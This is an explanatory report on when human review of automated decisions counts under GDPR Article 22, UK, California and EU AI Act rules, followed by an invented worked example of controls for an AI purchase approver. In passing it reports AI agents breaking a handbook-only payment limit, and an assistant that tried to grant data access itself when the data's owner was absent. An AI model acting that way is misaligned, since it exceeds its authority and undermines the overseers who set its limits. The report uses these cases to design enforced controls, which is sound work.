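European data-protection law would not normally stop the pump factory from letting software pay its invoices without human review, because the rules requiring human involvement protect individuals. They apply to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as refusing her a loan, dismissing her or cutting her pay. A company that uses software for such decisions may have to prove that a person really took part. In 2023, two European courts ruled on whether people or software had made such decisions. One case concerned credit scores from the German company SCHUFA, and the other concerned drivers whom Uber had shut out of its app.

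### Approvals that affect a person

The central rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention, but it sets no minimum amount of money that has to be at stake. Some common approvals are therefore easier to classify than others.

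| Approval | Does Article 22 cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's application for credit | Yes | The preamble gives it as an example |
| Ending a worker's contract or cutting his pay | Yes | He loses legal rights, income or both |
| An employee's expense claim | Possibly | Few people would suffer much from losing a €43 train fare, but €3,000 could matter, and the employer may have a legal duty to repay either |
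| Access to a computer system | Possibly | Losing a shared folder is a nuisance, but a driver who loses the app can't work |
| The factory's pump order | No | The consequences fall on the factory |
| A supplier's invoice | Usually not | The supplier is normally a company, though a self-employed plumber might have an argument |

A minor approval can become part of a serious decision. If an AI approver flags a salesman's $640 dinner, he has to find the guests' names. If the software also rates him as a likely fraudster and his employer dismisses him because of the rating, Article 22 may well apply. To tell whether it does, the company has to find out how people use the software's output.

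### Why a credit score was already a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in broad terms how it calculated scores, but called the details a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions, much as Workday says that it is employers who reject job applicants.

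The data-protection commissioner in the state of Hesse declined to intervene, and OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. The judges there asked the EU's highest court whether Article 22 applied to SCHUFA at all. In Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the answer depends on three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. There must be a decision. The judges read this word broadly enough to include calculating someone's creditworthiness.
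2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

The judges ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 could still cover SCHUFA even if a bank employee wrote the refusal letter.

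The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If the bank's refusal were the only step that counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. OQ could have asked both companies without getting an explanation. This is the problem of many hands, and the ruling reduces it by requiring the company that has the information to provide it.

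The ruling doesn't ban credit scores, because Article 22 permits an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Safeguards also apply, usually including the right to have a human intervene, to give one's own side and to contest the result. The court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), explains that the Wiesbaden judges still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. They had doubted that it did, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

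The judges gave no percentage for "strongly", and a refusal rate alone can mislead about how much the score affects decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 96 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 90 of them without seeing the score, the score accounts for only six refusals, but if they would have refused 40, it accounts for 56. A bank could estimate this number by hiding the score from staff for a sample of applications, though the judgment doesn't require it to.

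It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when one company both runs the software and makes the decision. The judges' concern about circumvention arose from a case involving a credit agency, a bank and a customer, whereas an employer with its own AI system can't say that another company holds the explanation. But the judges' broad definition of a decision doesn't require two companies. An employer whose managers nearly always follow an AI recommendation to dismiss someone should at least expect a worker's lawyer to cite SCHUFA.

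### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Uber used software with dozens of rules to detect possible fraud by drivers. The company told the courts that a risk team in Kraków investigated the software's alerts, and that two team members had to agree before Uber permanently deactivated a driver's account. In the first ruling in 2021, the judges accepted this as meaningful human intervention and rejected the drivers' claim, according to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*, a summary by the Dutch law firm De Clercq.

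On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided differently for three of the four drivers. *Uber judgment*, by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber had sent these drivers messages accusing them of fraud without giving details. Uber couldn't explain to the court how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them respond. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* adds that the court had no examples or numbers of cases in which the Kraków team had spoken to a suspended driver before making the final decision. The court found that Uber had not shown that the reviews were much more than "a purely symbolic act", as quoted by the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

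The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed him before deactivating his account, and nobody disputed this, so the judges found it plausible that a person had intervened. An interview is better evidence of involvement than a written procedure, but it doesn't prove that the interviewer listened or was still undecided.

The two courts heard much the same description of Uber's procedure. But the appeal judges wanted evidence that employees had followed it with these drivers, and a rule requiring two people to agree didn't provide that.

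The three drivers also won the right to know how the software had reached its results. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Explain it to me one more time), a commentary on this ruling and two related ones, Metikoš (2023) reports that the judges required Uber to disclose the factors considered and their general weighting. Uber could protect some trade secrets but couldn't withhold everything. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply and set penalties of €584,000, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

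Metikoš objects that the judges limited this right to decisions made solely by software. A company that adds a genuine human reviewer may therefore owe the worker less explanation of the algorithm, even if the reviewer relied heavily on it. The fourth driver got an interview, but the judges did not order the company to provide the information. Austria's regulator had earlier read the same right more broadly and granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated. Metikoš prefers that reading. It is also better for accountability, because a worker needs to know what the software contributed in order to question the person who relied on it.

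### A fine for suspensions that nobody reviewed

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other automated deactivations. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French regulator CNIL, describes the decision. CNIL had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found that no person took part when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or suspended or permanently removed drivers for low customer ratings. In the 2023 case Uber had at least described a team of reviewers.

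Uber plans to appeal. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber says fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also says few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, so we can infer little from its size about how much the drivers lost.

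Its treatment of temporary suspensions matters to any company that blocks first and reviews later. A driver can't earn while he is blocked, so the block may be a significant decision before anyone reviews it. If the reviewer is on holiday for two weeks, the driver loses two weeks' income, even if she then reinstates him within five minutes.

### Britain has replaced Article 22, and the EU may amend it

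In the EU, Article 22 still has its original wording. The European Commission proposed amending it on 19 November 2025, in the package described in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objects that the amendment would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

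In February 2026, national governments were examining a revised text, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), negotiators had provisionally agreed by June on the package's separate amendments to the EU's AI Act, but the privacy proposal had fallen behind. Companies in the EU should therefore follow the existing Article 22 until legislators adopt a change.

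Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has now replaced Article 22 of that version. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply retroactively. It describes a move from a general ban with exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. Companies can now automate many serious decisions if they inform people and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data, face tighter limits.

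The Act doesn't describe a meaningful reviewer in detail, so much depends on guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator. The ICO published a draft in March, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, the ICO expects the reviewer to have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because designers finish their work before the system makes a decision about any particular person. Writing the rules for an AI approver therefore doesn't qualify an administrator as its human reviewer.

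Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* adds that the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Ramp's arrangement, in which a manager can overrule an approval later, wouldn't meet this condition if a British employer used it for dismissals, though the later review could still serve as a safeguard. Final guidance was expected later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice, according to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*. ICO (2026), the regulator's draft impact assessment from May, mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

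### California's rules and the EU AI Act

California's privacy regulations contain the most explicit test of human involvement. They cover significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, education, employment, pay and healthcare. A reviewer's involvement counts only if she knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. The EU AI Act instead requires human oversight of certain "high-risk" systems, including many used for recruitment, dismissal and consumer credit.

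| Rules | If a person takes a meaningful part | If nobody does | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Article 22 normally doesn't apply, subject to SCHUFA | The company needs an exception and must provide safeguards | In force |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | The rules on automated decisions don't apply | The company must provide safeguards, with tighter limits on sensitive data | In force, with draft guidance |
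| California | The rules on automated decision-making technology don't apply | The company owes notice, access to information and, with exceptions, a way to opt out | Companies already using such systems must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The oversight duties still apply | The company may be in breach | Postponed |

A company can leave the scope of the Californian rules by giving its reviewers a real role, but this doesn't remove its duties under the AI Act. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. It also mentions automation bias. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

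These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, the agreement of 7 May postponed them, including the duty under Article 26(11) to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. The National Law Review reported in July that the amendments had entered into force. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI systems built into regulated products. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies, so employers in the EU can't treat the postponement as permission to automate dismissals.

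### Eighty rejections in ten minutes

Suppose a warehouse company uses AI to screen job applications. A manager opens a list of 80 applicants the software recommends rejecting and gets through it in ten minutes, or 7.5 seconds per applicant. Whether her involvement counts depends on four things stated or implied in the rules.

**Competence.** She probably knows what the warehouse needs. She also has to know what the software measures and where it tends to go wrong. For instance, it may treat two years spent caring for a parent as a lack of experience.

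**Information.** If her screen shows only a name and "poor match", she has no basis for agreeing or disagreeing. She needs the application and the reason for the recommendation. Sometimes she also needs to hear from the applicant, as Uber apparently did from the fourth driver.

None of these laws sets a minimum review time, but she can't analyse information she hasn't had time to read. In 7.5 seconds she could confirm that an applicant for a driving job has no licence, but she couldn't compare an unusual career with the job's requirements.

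**Authority.** She must be able to keep an applicant on the list before the rejection email goes out, without asking the software's owner for permission. She has less authority in practice than on paper if her boss questions her whenever she disagrees with the software but never when she agrees.

She had too little time for her involvement to count for most of the applicants, whatever her qualifications. Reviewing all 80 applications at three minutes each would take her four hours. She might have spent two minutes on each of four difficult applications, but that would have left 1.6 seconds for each of the other 76. Her involvement in those four decisions may count, though the company would need to show which four they were. It can't use them to prove that she considered the rest, because these rules protect each applicant separately.

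Accepting all 80 recommendations doesn't by itself prove she was careless, because they may all have been right. If the software wrongly rejects 5% of such applicants, and its errors are independent, the chance that a list of 80 contains no errors is 0.95⁸⁰, or 1.7%. If the error rate is 1%, the chance is 45%. A company that has never measured the error rate therefore can't tell whether perfect agreement is reassuring.

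The company could give her half a day to review the applicants, or admit that the software makes the decisions and meet the conditions for automated decisions. The second option would often be lawful in Britain with the required safeguards. In the EU, the company would need one of Article 22's exceptions, which is harder in recruitment because applicants who want a job are hardly free to refuse consent. Either way, the company should not record that she reviewed 80 people.

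### Longer queues without better decisions?

A finance director could object that such tests make people wait without improving the decisions. The research on reviewers' attention, discussed with Cigna's claims, partly supports this objection. Suppose a lender's software makes 1,000 credit decisions a week and gets 50 wrong. Staff spend five minutes reviewing each decision, or 83 hours a week in all. If they catch 15 of the 50 errors but wrongly reverse 2% of the 950 correct decisions, they create 19 new errors. The review would then occupy about two full-time staff and raise the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 54. Applicants would also wait longer whenever one of the reviewers was away.

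A defender of the tests can reply that the rules often allow a company to automate the decision and have a person review it only if the applicant contests it. If 50 of the 1,000 applicants contest the decision and each review takes half an hour, the work falls to 25 hours. The reviewer also has new information to consider, because the applicant can tell her what is wrong. But, as with Cigna's patients, people with good cases may not contest the decision, so the company would have to make contesting easy and check a sample of uncontested decisions.

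LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on public services in London, distinguishes two roles for human review. Human review can determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and it can be a task that data-protection law requires anyway. The objection is strongest when a company adds a reviewer only to avoid the label "automated". The reviewer may do little to improve accuracy, and if the Amsterdam court was right, her involvement may also deprive the affected person of an explanation of the algorithm.

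The objection is weaker when the person knows something that the software doesn't. Suppose Uber's system flags a driver for a long detour that he took because the police had closed a bridge. Two employees in Kraków could study the same location data and agree that it looked like fraud, but if one of them phoned him, she could find out about the bridge.

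## A purchasing department redesigns its approvals: a worked example

An employee who phones a driver and learns that a bridge is closed adds information the software lacked. Reviewing most purchase requests adds no such information, so a company that has a person examine every one will pay for many reviews that change nothing. It needs a way to decide which requests a person should review, and a way to check the others afterwards. The department below is invented, and so are its figures unless a source is named.

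### Ten thousand requests and one manager

Suppose the company that owns the pump factory has several other plants and a central purchasing department, which receives 10,000 requests a year. One manager has to approve them all. A proper review takes 12 minutes, so reviewing all of them would take 2,000 hours. He spends 50 of the 250 working days visiting plants and suppliers, which leaves him 1,600 hours even if he does nothing else. He therefore falls behind or approves requests without reading them, and probably does both. A request waits two working days on average.

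The finance director sorts the requests before she looks at any software.

| Kind of request | Requests a year | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue items at a contracted price, under $1,000 | 2,000 | Fixed rule |
| Other cancellable orders from listed suppliers, up to $9,000 | 5,000 | AI approver |
| Cancellable orders from listed suppliers, above $9,000 | 400 | Manager |
| Orders that the company can't cancel | 900 | Manager |
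| Orders from new suppliers | 600 | Manager, after accounts has checked the supplier |
| Changes to a supplier's bank details | 300 | Accounts, after phoning the supplier |
| Incomplete or contradictory requests | 800 | Manager |

The fixed rule comes first because a language model adds nothing when the item, price and supplier already match a contract. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends asking at the start whether simpler automation would be more reliable. COSO is a private body sponsored by five American accounting and auditing associations, and most listed American companies use its general framework for internal control.

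The AI approver can approve a request or escalate it, but it can't refuse one, so every refusal comes from a person.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how Dayos, a Singapore software company, divided its internal IT requests in a similar way. Dayos scored each type of request on the harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and someone audits a selection of them every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it doesn't touch the riskiest 10%. The case study doesn't include error rates, so it isn't evidence that the design works.

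### When a review is worth $18

A human review pays for itself when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

error rate × share of value lost × amount × extra detection > review cost + delay cost

The error rate is the share of requests that the company ought to refuse, here 2%. When a bad order goes through, the company loses half its value on average, because it can return or resell some of the goods. Extra detection is the share of bad requests that the AI approver would let through but a person would stop, here 20 percentage points. Twelve minutes of the manager's time cost $12 and two days of waiting cost $6, or $18 in all. The review is therefore worthwhile for amounts above

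$18 / (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2) = $9,000

The 5,000 orders that go to the AI approver average $1,200, and 100 of them are bad. The AI escalates 70 of these and approves the other 30, which cost the company $18,000. If the manager also reviewed all 5,000, he would stop 20 of those 30 and save $12,000, but the reviews would cost $90,000. For the 400 larger orders, which average $25,000, reviews cost $7,200 and save about $20,000.

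The least certain number is the extra detection, and the threshold depends heavily on it.

| Extra detection by the person | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 40 points | $4,500 |
| 20 points | $9,000 |
| 10 points | $18,000 |
| 5 points | $36,000 |
| None | No order is large enough |

A manager who catches no more bad requests than the AI may still be useful if he catches different ones. Suppose each catches 70% of bad requests. If he replaces the AI, he adds nothing. If he reviews the orders that the AI has passed and their mistakes are unrelated, he catches 70% of the 30% that it missed. That adds 21 percentage points, and the threshold is about $8,600. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, he adds 10.5 points and the threshold rises to about $17,100. If he sees the AI's recommendation first and follows it, he adds almost nothing. He should therefore judge the larger orders before he sees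 what the AI recommended.

The department could measure extra detection by having the AI and the manager each judge 100 requests known to be bad. If the AI misses 30 and the manager catches 20 of those, the estimate is 20 points. But with only 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 to 29 points, so the threshold could be anywhere from $6,200 to $13,500. The finance director would be wise to start with a limit of $1,000 and raise it as results come in. Bryan Sng, who co-founded a company that sells AI accounting agents, gave similar advice in INTHEBLACK, the magazine of the professional body CPA Australia. He would first test an agent on work with known answers, and reduce oversight only when evidence shows it is reliable, "not just because three months have passed".

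Delay also changes the threshold. If the manager has fewer requests to review and they wait only half a day, a review costs $13.50 and the threshold drops to $6,750. If he is away and a request waits five days, the review costs $27 and the threshold rises to $13,500. If the department applied the formula literally, the AI would approve larger orders whenever the manager travels. Having a stand-in review them promptly is better, provided he detects about as much as the manager does.

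The formula also omits the cost of refusing good requests. If the reviewer refuses one good request in 100 and each of these refusals costs $100, the average review costs about $1 more and the threshold becomes roughly $9,500.

### Irreversible orders, new suppliers and bank details

The $9,000 threshold applies only to orders that fit its assumptions. With the same $18 cost but different assumptions, also invented, the formula gives much lower thresholds for three kinds of request.

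| Request | Error rate | Share of value lost | Extra detection | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellable order, listed supplier | 2% | 50% | 20 points | $9,000 |
| Order that the company can't cancel | 2% | 100% | 20 points | $4,500 |
| Order from a new supplier | 5% | 80% | 30 points | $1,500 |
| Payment after a change of bank details | 5% | 100% | 90 points | $400 |

The department could simply set these lower limits, but it has good reasons to send all such requests to a person.

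Later checks can't stop a mistaken purchase if the company can't cancel the order. By the time a sample check shows that the AI approver made a mistake, the supplier may already be making the custom part. IMDA advises companies to require human approval before irreversible actions, and notes that an action can be hard to reverse because it creates a contract.

The AI has no earlier orders to compare when a supplier is new, so its error rate on familiar suppliers is a poor guide to how well it will do. A dishonest supplier who learns that nobody reviews orders below $1,500 can also quote $1,400 to avoid review.

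A change of bank details has no amount of its own, but it redirects every later payment. If the factory pays a supplier $8,400 a month and nobody notices the false account for three months, one wrong approval costs $25,200. A second person who reads the same email is unlikely to help much, so the accounts department phones the supplier on the number it already has, never the one in the request. Most of the 90 points in the table come from the phone call, and a clerk who approves the change without phoning may add none of them. The 90 points are an assumption, and neither COSO nor IMDA reports how many forged changes such calls catch.

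### Sampling what the AI approved

The AI approves about 4,900 orders a year that no person examines first. A random sample shows how often it is wrong.

If 1% of the department's approvals are wrong, the chance that a sample of n approvals contains no error is 0.99ⁿ. For 299 approvals this is just under 5%, so the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one error. But if reviewers notice only half of the errors, they find one in just 0.5% of approvals, and the department needs to sample 598 approvals for a 95% chance that somebody notices an error (0.995⁵⁹⁸ is also just under 5%).

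A clean sample doesn't prove that there are no errors. In the invented department, 30 bad orders among 4,900 approvals is an error rate of about 0.6%, and a sample of 299 has roughly a one in six chance of missing all of them. From a clean sample of that size, the finance director can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 1%, and only if the reviewers would catch every bad order in it.

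She also needs to know soon after something goes wrong. An annual sample in December would be little help if the vendor had changed the model in March. The department therefore samples 60 approvals a month, or 720 a year. If the error rate jumps to 5%, the first month's sample has a 95% chance of including at least one error. A reviewer who notices half of the errors has a 78% chance of spotting at least one. The reviewers check about 15 approvals each week because listed suppliers let the company cancel an order within five working days.

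Each month an internal auditor also mixes 12 bad requests of her own into the sample, such as an altered quotation or a pump of the wrong size, to measure how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 72 of the 144 planted in a year, their detection rate is about 50%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 58%. Even at 42%, a sample of 712 would be large enough, so the planned 720 is just sufficient.

Planted requests may also keep reviewers alert, because one item in six is now bad instead of one in 160. Bursts of frequent targets helped in the visual-search experiments, although those used pictures rather than requests. COSO lists tests with prepared cases as one way to check an AI system, but gives no results from a company that planted bad requests among real ones.

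The AI approver should receive some planted requests too. The purchasing system has to recognize them by a mark that neither the AI nor the reviewers can see, and block them before an order reaches a supplier.

Random samples are less reliable against deliberate fraud, which may involve only a few orders. If two employees get ten invented orders past the AI in a year, the 720 sampled approvals have a 79% chance of including at least one, but the overall chance that a reviewer notices at least one is only 53%. The department therefore also reviews some approvals that look suspicious, such as orders just below the limit or one requester's repeated use of the same small supplier. In INTHEBLACK, Collin Jin, an audit specialist at Deloitte China, also recommended combining random checks with automatic rules, but the article gives his opinion without measurements.

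With the planted requests, reviewers examine 864 items a year, which takes 173 hours and costs about $10,400.

### Spending limits, holds and a stand-in

The AI approver normally approves 20 orders a day worth $24,000. If it began approving every request, and each was just below its limit, it could commit the company to $180,000 in a day. The purchasing system therefore stops automatic approvals once they reach $60,000 and sends the remaining requests to a person. It also adds up each employee's orders from each supplier over 30 days, so if an employee splits a $17,800 machine into two $8,900 orders, the second goes to the manager.

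These limits belong in the purchasing system rather than the AI's instructions, since the AI agents in *EAIR* usually broke a payment limit that existed only in a handbook. IMDA also prefers limits that the software enforces by fixed logic, and describes a payroll agent with such a limit at the Hong Kong company Terminal 3. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and the hardware blocks anything outside the agent's authority. The case study describes the design but doesn't report how often it prevented a mistake.

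Holding an order for a day gives people time to stop a mistake before it reaches the supplier, but holding every order would cost more than it saved. The AI wrongly approves about 0.6% of orders, so the expected loss on a $1,200 order is $3.60. A day's delay costs $3, so the hold would have to catch 83% of the bad orders to pay for itself. For $6,000 orders, catching 17% is enough. The department therefore holds only orders above $3,000, about 500 a year, and messages the requester with the item, price and supplier. For smaller orders it relies on the suppliers' cancellation terms. Neither COSO nor IMDA gives figures on how many mistakes people catch during such a hold, so the department should keep its own count and drop the hold if people catch hardly any.

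People still decide about 3,070 requests a year, including the 70 bad ones that the AI escalates. This takes about two and a half hours a day. When the manager is away, a named deputy who doesn't make requests takes over, using the deputy's own login. The reviewers also sample the deputy's approvals. The evidence for using a deputy is the arithmetic on travel claims rather than a trial, but the arrangement is familiar and easy to set up.

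If the manager and the deputy are both unreachable, the request waits. IMDA recommends that systems deny an action by default in this situation, which is the opposite of the rule that treats a late claim as approved. A day's delay costs the company $3 per request on average, a reasonable price for not letting software approve an order from a new supplier it has no information about. Delay costs much more when a failed pump has stopped a production line, so the finance director is third on the list of approvers.

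IMDA also suggests tracking how often people overrule an agent and how long they take to respond. If the manager's average review falls from 12 minutes to 40 seconds and he approves everything, he is probably not checking the requests properly. The requests could also all be good, but the department can find out by mixing in test requests that he should refuse.

On these assumptions, the AI approver saves $90,000 a year in reviews and waiting. Sampling costs $10,400, the additional bad orders cost $12,000 and the holds cost $1,500, which leaves about $66,000 before the price of the software. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a human can be cheaper than an AI agent for high-stakes tasks because of the cost of monitoring the agent. The AI is cheaper here, but the saving depends on how the manager reviewed requests before. If he had been giving each request 30 seconds and catching nothing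 that the AI would miss, the company would save only about $21,000, nearly all of it from shorter waits.

### Who owns the AI approver?

David Lee Kuo Chuen, a business professor at Singapore University of Social Sciences, told INTHEBLACK that companies should extend their delegation of authority to AI agents. Each finance agent that can take significant actions would have an identity, a human sponsor, a permitted purpose, a financial limit, approved tools, an expiry date and a way to revoke its authority. The hypothetical department adds an entry with these details to the document that lists the manager's limits. The entry expires after a year, so somebody has to review the agent's results before renewing it.

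| Role | Who | Powers | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Finance director | Sets the limits and answers for the results | Can't change the settings alone |
| Administrator | Systems specialist | Edits the policy and settings after a second person agrees | Can't approve orders or review the sample |
| Approver of escalated requests | Purchasing manager, then his deputy | Approves or refuses | Can't change the AI's limits |
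| Reviewers | Accounts staff, with planted requests from internal audit | Report errors and suspend the AI | Can't change the settings |

The finance director is the owner because she can lower the limit, pay for more reviewers or end the arrangement. COSO requires an owner to have both this kind of authority and accountability for the outcome. Before the AI goes live, she signs a statement that she expects it to approve about 30 bad orders a year and accepts this. She can't know which orders these will be, but an auditor can ask why she accepted 30 and what she did when the number reached 60.

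COSO also recommends separating the people who configure an AI system from those who approve or review its output. Otherwise an administrator could loosen a rule, order something for himself and leave the approval out of the review sample.

The AI approver has its own login. If it used the manager's, the records would show him approving orders while he was on a plane. A shared or borrowed login also gives software more power than it needs. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product developer Vivek Vuppala describes a test of an AI assistant meant to file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that the data's owner was out and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. Vuppala recommends that the application block any such attempt, whatever prompted it, and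 that the assistant offer a backup approver if the company has named one. This is one anecdote, but it shows how a manager's absence can lead software to exceed its role.

Agents can also inherit too much access from the employees who create them. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten specialists in AI governance. One described how an agent built by someone with access to patients' records could reveal them to a colleague who lacks that access. Elsayed and Jones also report a survey of 370 executives, in which 80% rated automatic blocks on agents that break policy as critical or highly critical, and 76% said the same of audit trails. The survey shows what executives want but doesn't test whether these controls prevent losses. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells governance software.

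In the invented department, the AI approver's login lets it read requests and approve them within its limits. It can't add a supplier, change bank details, raise its own limit or edit the log.

Agents with separate logins can still do together what none of them could do alone. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes an unnamed company whose agents closed sales, booked revenue, bought services and updated commissions in four different systems. Every action was authorised, but in 87 cases the company paid more commission than it earned on the sale. Acciarri and Sullivan are consultants at PwC and give no source for the case, so it is best treated as an illustration. The purchasing department could have the same problem if one agent drafted a request, another chose the supplier and a third approved the order. The department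 therefore requires one person to ask for the goods and a different person to confirm that they arrived.

For each approval, the log keeps the request and its attachments, the AI's instructions and output, and the versions of the policy and the model. Vendors sometimes update a model without telling customers, so the contract has to require notice. IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes in wording and a full one for a new model. The department tests each new model on old requests and planted ones before using it. If the vendor has already changed the model and can't restore the earlier version, the administrator suspends the AI until the tests are complete.

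The finance director, the manager, his deputy and the reviewers can each suspend the AI immediately, but only the finance director can restart it, after recording why. While the AI is suspended, people must review another 20 requests a day, which takes four hours. If nobody has time for these reviews, employees will hesitate to suspend it. Two buyers from other teams therefore learn to review orders. The department also practises working without the AI for one day each quarter, since IMDA warns that staff who rely on agents may lose the skills they need to do essential work when the agents fail.

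### Sarbanes-Oxley and the auditor

If the company's shares trade in the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies. Under section 302, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must personally certify each annual and quarterly report. They take responsibility for the company's controls, state that they have evaluated them, and tell the auditor and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses and any fraud by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls. Section 404 requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting each year, and a larger listed company's outside auditor must also give an opinion on that control.

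Neither section requires a person to approve every purchase, so the company may use an AI approver. But the finance director, who is also the chief financial officer, can't certify the controls if her only evidence is the vendor's claim of 99% accuracy. The samples, the planted requests and the record of suspensions give her evidence to evaluate each quarter. If the AI approver materially changes how the company controls its spending, the company may also have to disclose the change.

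The auditor follows AS 2201, a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board standard. Auditors focus on the controls that matter most for the financial statements and test both how those controls are designed and whether they worked in practice. The most serious finding is a material weakness, which means there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time.

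A foolish purchase that the company records correctly isn't a misstatement. The 30 bad orders total $36,000, which would be far too small to matter in the accounts of most listed companies. An invented supplier is more worrying because the company may record an expense for goods that never existed. A fault that affects thousands of orders could become material. The auditor will therefore be interested in the daily limit and the comparison of invoices with deliveries, perhaps more than in the AI's judgement about pumps.

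AS 2201 also allows lighter testing of automated controls. A fixed rule gives the same result every time, so auditors often test it only once or a few times. If it hasn't changed and the controls over the software are sound, they may be able to rely partly on an earlier year's test. This works for the fixed rule for catalogue items but not for the AI approver, which may answer differently when the wording of a request changes or the vendor updates the model. Acciarri and Sullivan likewise recommend continuous monitoring and broader samples for agents, because traditional periodic testing depends on stable behaviour.

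COSO bases the amount of evidence a company needs on whether management relies on the AI, that is, uses its output as part of the evidence that a financial-reporting control works. If management does, the company has to document the instructions, settings and model version, explain how it chose its sample and resolved the exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control. Less evidence may be enough when management does not rely on the AI. COSO's example is an employee who repeats the AI's work on all items or a sample and documents the approval.

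The monthly sample is weak grounds for placing the department in the second group, because reviewers examine only about 15% of the AI's approvals and the others take effect without them. The finance director would do better to meet the stricter standard, which requires little that she isn't already keeping. Alternatively, she could base her financial-reporting evidence on the comparison of orders, deliveries and invoices, and treat the AI's approval as a way to reduce waste. She would need to agree this with the auditor before the year starts. COSO's guidance isn't law, and an auditor may ask for more.

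### Singapore's framework

Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The first version was published in January 2026 and version 1.5 in May. Companies outside Singapore can also use the framework's four parts as a checklist.

| Part of the framework | What the department does | What remains open |
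|---|---|---|
| Assess and limit the risks beforehand | Sorts requests by reversibility and risk, and enforces limits in the purchasing system | Every order creates a contract, and cancellation terms cover only some of the risk |
| Make people meaningfully accountable | Names an owner and tests whether reviewers notice errors | It will take months of planted requests to measure this well |
| Use technical controls | Tests the AI before use, raises its limit gradually and keeps a log | The vendor may not give notice of every change |
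| Help users act responsibly | Tells employees when software approved an order and whom to contact | Employees may stop reading the messages |

IMDA also lists payments among the irreversible actions that should need human approval. The company's treasurer therefore still releases them, but she has about 40 to release each day. If she looks only at the total before clicking, her approval delays payments without providing a real check.

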